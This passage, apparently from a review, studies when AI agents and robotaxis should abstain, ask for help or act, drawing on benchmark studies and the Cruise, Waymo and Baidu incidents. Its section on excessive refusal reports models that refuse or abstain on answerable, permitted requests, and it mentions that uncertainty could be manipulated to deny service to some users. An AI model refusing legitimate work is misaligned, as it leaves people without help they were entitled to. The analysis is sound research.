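A model may fail to abstain even when it produces a useful uncertainty signal, because it does not use that signal to select actions. Lin, Lan and colleagues suggest this explanation for the robot results in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). They did not test it on the robot planners, but studies of question answering support it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but still fail to abstain.

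A model may also use its confidence but set the threshold too low. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, it acted as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63. When its instructions stated a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence. A one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

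If the signal exists, a separate rule could use it to decide when a model should abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes stopping a model partway through its reasoning once the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for abstaining, and proves that this rule never lowers the average reward. The proof assumes the true expected reward is known, but a real system would have to estimate it.

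### Why a risk threshold can be the wrong rule

The confidence formula works for a single question because abstaining always earns the same. An agent in the middle of a task has several ways to interrupt itself, and their value changes as the task goes on. Lin and colleagues, who credit the argument to earlier work, therefore propose judging each possible interruption by its advantage:

advantage = expected value after interrupting − expected value of continuing

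In the running example, stopping has an advantage of −0.4 and asking a perfect helper has an advantage of +0.5 before any penalty, even though the risk is the same. The agent therefore cannot use the level of risk alone to choose between stopping and asking.

Equal risks can also call for different decisions. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Suppose that each action has a 20% chance of being wrong, that opening the wrong file does 0.1 units of harm and misdirecting the email does 5, and that asking prevents the error but takes up user time equivalent to 0.2 units. The expected benefit of asking is then 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.18 for the file and 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = +0.8 for the email, so the agent should ask only before sending the email. A fixed risk threshold would treat the two actions the same,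 interrupting both if set at 15% and neither if set at 25%. Risk also doesn't show whether asking can still help, since the risk of failure is 100% after the email has gone to the wrong person, when asking can no longer prevent the error.

If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user what they meant. If the agent lacks a fact, it should usually look it up, because the user may not know it either.

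An agent that checks its confidence at every step can still be likely to fail a long task. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right always passes an 83% threshold, but it has only a 36% chance of completing twenty independent steps without an error. Real steps are rarely independent. Lin and colleagues give an example of two steps that each succeed half of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if both depend on the same coin landing heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

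Lin and colleagues also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task, when an agent may already have done something it cannot undo. Estimating advantage would require better information than stated confidence, as well as an estimate of how much harm each action could do.

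### Excessive refusal

Making a model abstain more is easy. When Yeke and colleagues added a written abstention policy and some examples to the instructions for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, its abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6%. But the test included no ordinary requests, so a robot that refused every instruction would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the model had learned to recognize bad instructions or had just become reluctant to act.

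*AbstentionBench* includes answerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions about when to abstain, the models abstained more often without many more needless abstentions. In some of Pan and colleagues' tests, however, more cautious models did worse on answerable questions. On the questions with unclear intent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained whenever it should have, but about a fifth of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered. Pan and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On one dataset, it then answered 70% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with at least 87% for models trained in other ways.

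False alarms can outnumber correct stops when invalid commands are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 commands are invalid, a checker with the error rates that Althoubi reports stops about 19 of them, along with 98 valid ones. More than four out of five stops are then unnecessary, and a user who has to approve each stopped command may no longer read the warnings.

Needless abstentions may also affect some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that AWA-RL rewards abstention most on topics the model knows least, which often concern minority cultures or less widely used languages. People who ask about these topics could repeatedly get no answer. Rabanser shows that someone could manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service to certain users while keeping its overall accuracy high.

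### Whether abstention survives further training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one taught. Kirichenko and colleagues tested saved versions of the Tülu 3 models from successive stages. Training on example answers and then on human preferences mostly made the models abstain more where they should, but abstention on questions with missing information dropped sharply during the example-answer stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, then lowered abstention.

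This is what one would expect from the GRPO example, although Tülu 3 used a different algorithm. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer and guessing sometimes succeeds, training favors guessing. But Tülu 3's developers were not trying to teach abstention, so the test does not show how well a deliberately trained habit would last. Zhang and colleagues measured their agents at the end of abstention training, before any later training could have changed them.

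Labels that teach a model when to express uncertainty can also become outdated during training. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which trains a model on correct answers followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model answered the question correctly before training. If the model later learns an answer, training on the old label encourages needless caution, and if it forgets one, the label encourages false confidence. AWA-RL has a similar weakness because it estimates each question's difficulty once, before training, and its later correction depends only on the abstention rate of the whole batch.

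## Robotaxis that stop and call for help

Most of the agents in the previous sections can stop without penalty. Liaw and Plaut fix the reward for abstaining at 0, and in the Dayan and Huys model a stopped train of thought restarts. On a public road, a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, therefore test the assumption that not acting is safe. They pause when their software is uncertain and defer to remote staff, and companies now run hundreds of them in ordinary traffic.

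These cars are not known to use the kind of learned inhibition modeled above. Parts of their software learn from data, but engineers appear to have programmed the cars to stop and ask for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and request remote assistance when unsure. Their record is still evidence about the effects of stopping and asking for help, whether those responses are learned or programmed.

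### A pullover with a person under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived, according to Carrier Management (2024).

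The car moved the second time because its fallback after the collision was to try to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Here that meant pulling over out of traffic. The collision detector had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the software had not detected anyone under the car.

The car's data included evidence against this interpretation. Its software had last correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping, but its software had not recognized the cause. If it had not stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

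A simple calculation shows how much the fallback depended on the reading. Suppose staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm, pulling over does none if nobody is under the car, and pulling over with someone there does 100. Pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is there is below 1%. A car that has just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away has no basis for an estimate that low.

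Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw that it "was already pulling over to the side", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. He suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic encouraged the designers to get cars moving quickly. If he is right, an attempt to make stopping less disruptive to other road users contributed to a much worse injury.

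Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that keeps them stationary in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permit, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. The software still has to recognize this kind of crash, since staying put would be wrong in some other situations, such as when a car has stopped next to a fire.

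### A city of dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when it had far fewer cars.

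Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator a fuller account. Lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the company saw no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help.

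More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and not all of them involved dark signals. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of them, at least three-quarters of the crossings would have had no such delay. The harm depended on where the delayed cars stood, which these figures don't measure.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire, and a city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting the company's co-chief executive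 about the blocked fire engine.

The agency concedes that it cannot use its records to cleanly separate the effects of stalled robotaxis from those of the power cut. It counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes busy staff did not record them all. The backlog of requests does not explain every incident, because firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., well before the surge. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because ending the rides did not clear the cars from the streets.

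### Why the requests arrived together

Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo cars had correctly identified their immediate surroundings, since the traffic lights were out. The assumption that remote staff would answer promptly was wrong. Remote staff can serve a large fleet when cars run into trouble at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help within the same hour.

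Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many cars it has per remote operator, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose ten operators can handle 1,200 requests an hour, at 30 seconds each. If 800 cars each request help once per hour of driving, the operators keep up easily, and about seven cars are stopped at any moment. If each car requests help twice per hour of driving, the fleet would make 1,600 requests an hour if all of them were moving, which is more than the operators can handle. The queue then grows until 200 cars are stopped, about thirty times as many as before, and each request takes ten minutes.

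Stopped robotaxis can also make the blockage harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request as a separate problem. The congestion also slows the crews who come to move the cars by hand. There were just over 60 such retrievals, according to city and company figures.

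Koopman told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. These views are compatible, because Waymo could have shortened the queue of requests either by taking cars off the road earlier or by letting them request fewer checks.

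Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo manager said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such an area no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. One message from the company thus replaces requests that hundreds of cars would otherwise send separately. An agent in the mentor algorithms of Plaut and colleagues also reuses an answer in similar situations, but Waymo's answer is shared across the whole fleet.

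When many cars share the same answer, they can all be wrong at once. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the dark light as a four-way stop would have been a mistake. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, partly because of how they handled intersections under manual control. A car told to ask for help less often has to detect such exceptions by itself.

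Waiting for a remote answer might have prevented the dragging in 2023, but it blocked streets in 2025. The difference is partly in how many cars need help at once. Serious collisions seldom happen to many cars in a fleet at the same time, so staff can usually respond to one within seconds. A company can therefore require cars to wait after every collision, even if it can't have them wait at every dark traffic light.

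### When the helper disappears

A fleet can also lose all access to help. On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk fallback. Several drivers behind them could not stop in time and ran into them. One passenger was stranded on an elevated road for almost two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the in-car phone brought effective help.

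The cause is less certain than this account suggests. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites a police notice that gave a system fault as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. Baidu restarted a limited service in outlying districts in August, but by early September it had not published the cause or the details of its fixes. If the reported cause is right, the cars stopped in live traffic because they had lost the connection they would have used to call for help.

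A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to handle the situation with its onboard software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December power cut in San Francisco also disrupted cellular networks, and that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake there.

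Waiting also uses up resources. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. By waiting, these cars lost the option of acting later, which a pause is supposed to preserve.

### When not acting pays −1

In the running example, the reward for not acting has so far been 0. Suppose it is −1 instead, as it might be for a car that stops in a traffic lane. The gamble is still worth +0.4, but almost every decision based on it changes.

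| | Not acting pays 0 | Not acting pays −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of accepting the gamble | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance of loss at which the agent should stop accepting | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| Size of loss at which it should stop accepting | 9 | 19 |
| Benefit of a perfect helper who answers at once | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agent that averages the worst share of outcomes accepts if the share exceeds | 60% | 30% |

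The helper is worth less because avoiding a loss now means taking −1 instead of 0. Delay matters even more. If each round of waiting lowers the agent's reward by 1, a perfect helper who takes half a round to answer leaves the agent with 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it would do better to accept the gamble without help.

A rule that stops at any prediction of harm is also no longer justified, because it chooses refusal, which causes a certain harm of 1, over accepting, which has an expected harm of 0.5. The fear signal of Mahajan and colleagues can make this problem worse, because their agent responds to punishment by withdrawing, even when withdrawing causes the punishment. If the agent always refuses, its punishment value for the situation rises from 0.5 to 1. With a fixed fear weight above 0.58, it then continues to refuse.

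If stopping were always worth a known −1, adding 1 to every reward would make it worth 0 again and turn the gamble into +2 or −4, and the earlier methods would apply. On a road, however, the value of stopping depends on the place and the moment. It may be close to 0 at an empty curb and far below −1 in front of an ambulance. An agent that does not know which situation it faces has no action that is guaranteed to be safe, which brings back the Heaven or Hell problem that abstaining was meant to solve.

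The agent may also never observe the penalty for stopping, because someone else bears it. If its reward function gives 0 for stopping when the true value is −1, it will refuse gambles with a chance of loss between one in six and one in three, although accepting them would be better overall. The car's designers learn of the ambulance's delay only if somebody records and reports it. San Francisco's agencies say they do not know when and where Waymo's long stops happened, because the company treats the detailed data as confidential.

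Both kinds of mistake appeared within days of each other in November 2026. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11 after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incident involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A week later, Waymos that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Making the cars more cautious everywhere might have kept them out of the construction zone, but it would probably have left more of them stopped in the road during the storm.
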